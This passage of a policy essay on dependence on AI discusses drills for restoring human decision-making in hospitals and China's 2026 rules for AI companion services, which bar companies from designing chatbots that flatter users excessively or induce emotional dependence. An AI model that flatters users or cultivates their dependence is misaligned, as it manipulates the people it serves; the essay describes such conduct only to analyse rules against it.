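Moon and Boudreaux's proposal to benchmark reversibility is more demanding. An organisation would assess whether it could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping expertise, institutional knowledge and the means of deliberating together. A hospital could do this by having staff schedule one day's operations by hand each month and recording how long they took and what went wrong. This would also give staff practice, but it would take them away from other work, and a hospital already short of staff might reasonably object. A fallback is less useful when staff often fail to notice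 that the AI has gone wrong, so the drills may be worth the time only if the hospital also spends money on detecting failures.

### What China's rules cover

China has gone furthest in writing rules about dependence on AI, though its rules cover only a narrow group of products. A Chinese standards body listed "addiction and dependence" on human-like AI among the risks in its September 2025 safety framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese policy discussions also often cited the American case of Character.ai, which makes companion chatbots. Five government agencies then issued interim measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

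Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through China's rules article by article. Companies may not flatter users excessively, induce emotional dependence or design a service to replace real social contact. When a user shows signs of addiction, the company has to remind her that the content comes from AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, tell her how long she has been using the service. It must let her leave as soon as she asks, without trying to prolong the conversation, and let her copy or delete her chat history. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and they get a special mode with time limits. A company must submit a safety assessment before it launches a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones.

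Several of these provisions match remedies for poor self-control. The easy exit removes an obstacle for someone who has decided to stop, and the time limits impose a restriction on minors that they didn't choose. For adults, the two-hour message is only a reminder. It might help someone who has lost track of time, but a person who knows how long she has been talking can dismiss it.

The rules would cover almost nothing in Ruth's year. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and they expressly exclude work assistants, question-and-answer services and educational tools. But a person can lose a skill to a tool without feeling attached to it. Even if the rules covered Ruth's assistant, she would probably never see a two-hour reminder, because she hands over her emails a few minutes at a time.

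Enforcement may be weak as well. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from about $1,500 to $15,000 in serious cases and up to about $30,000 when users come to physical harm, amounts that are trivial for a large company. The power to suspend a service or stop it from registering new users matters more. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before they list it. Latham & Watkins think the measures are unlikely to reach providers outside China. To find out whether the rules reduce dependence, researchers would need to track the same people's use before and after July 2026 and compare it with that of similar people the rules don't cover.
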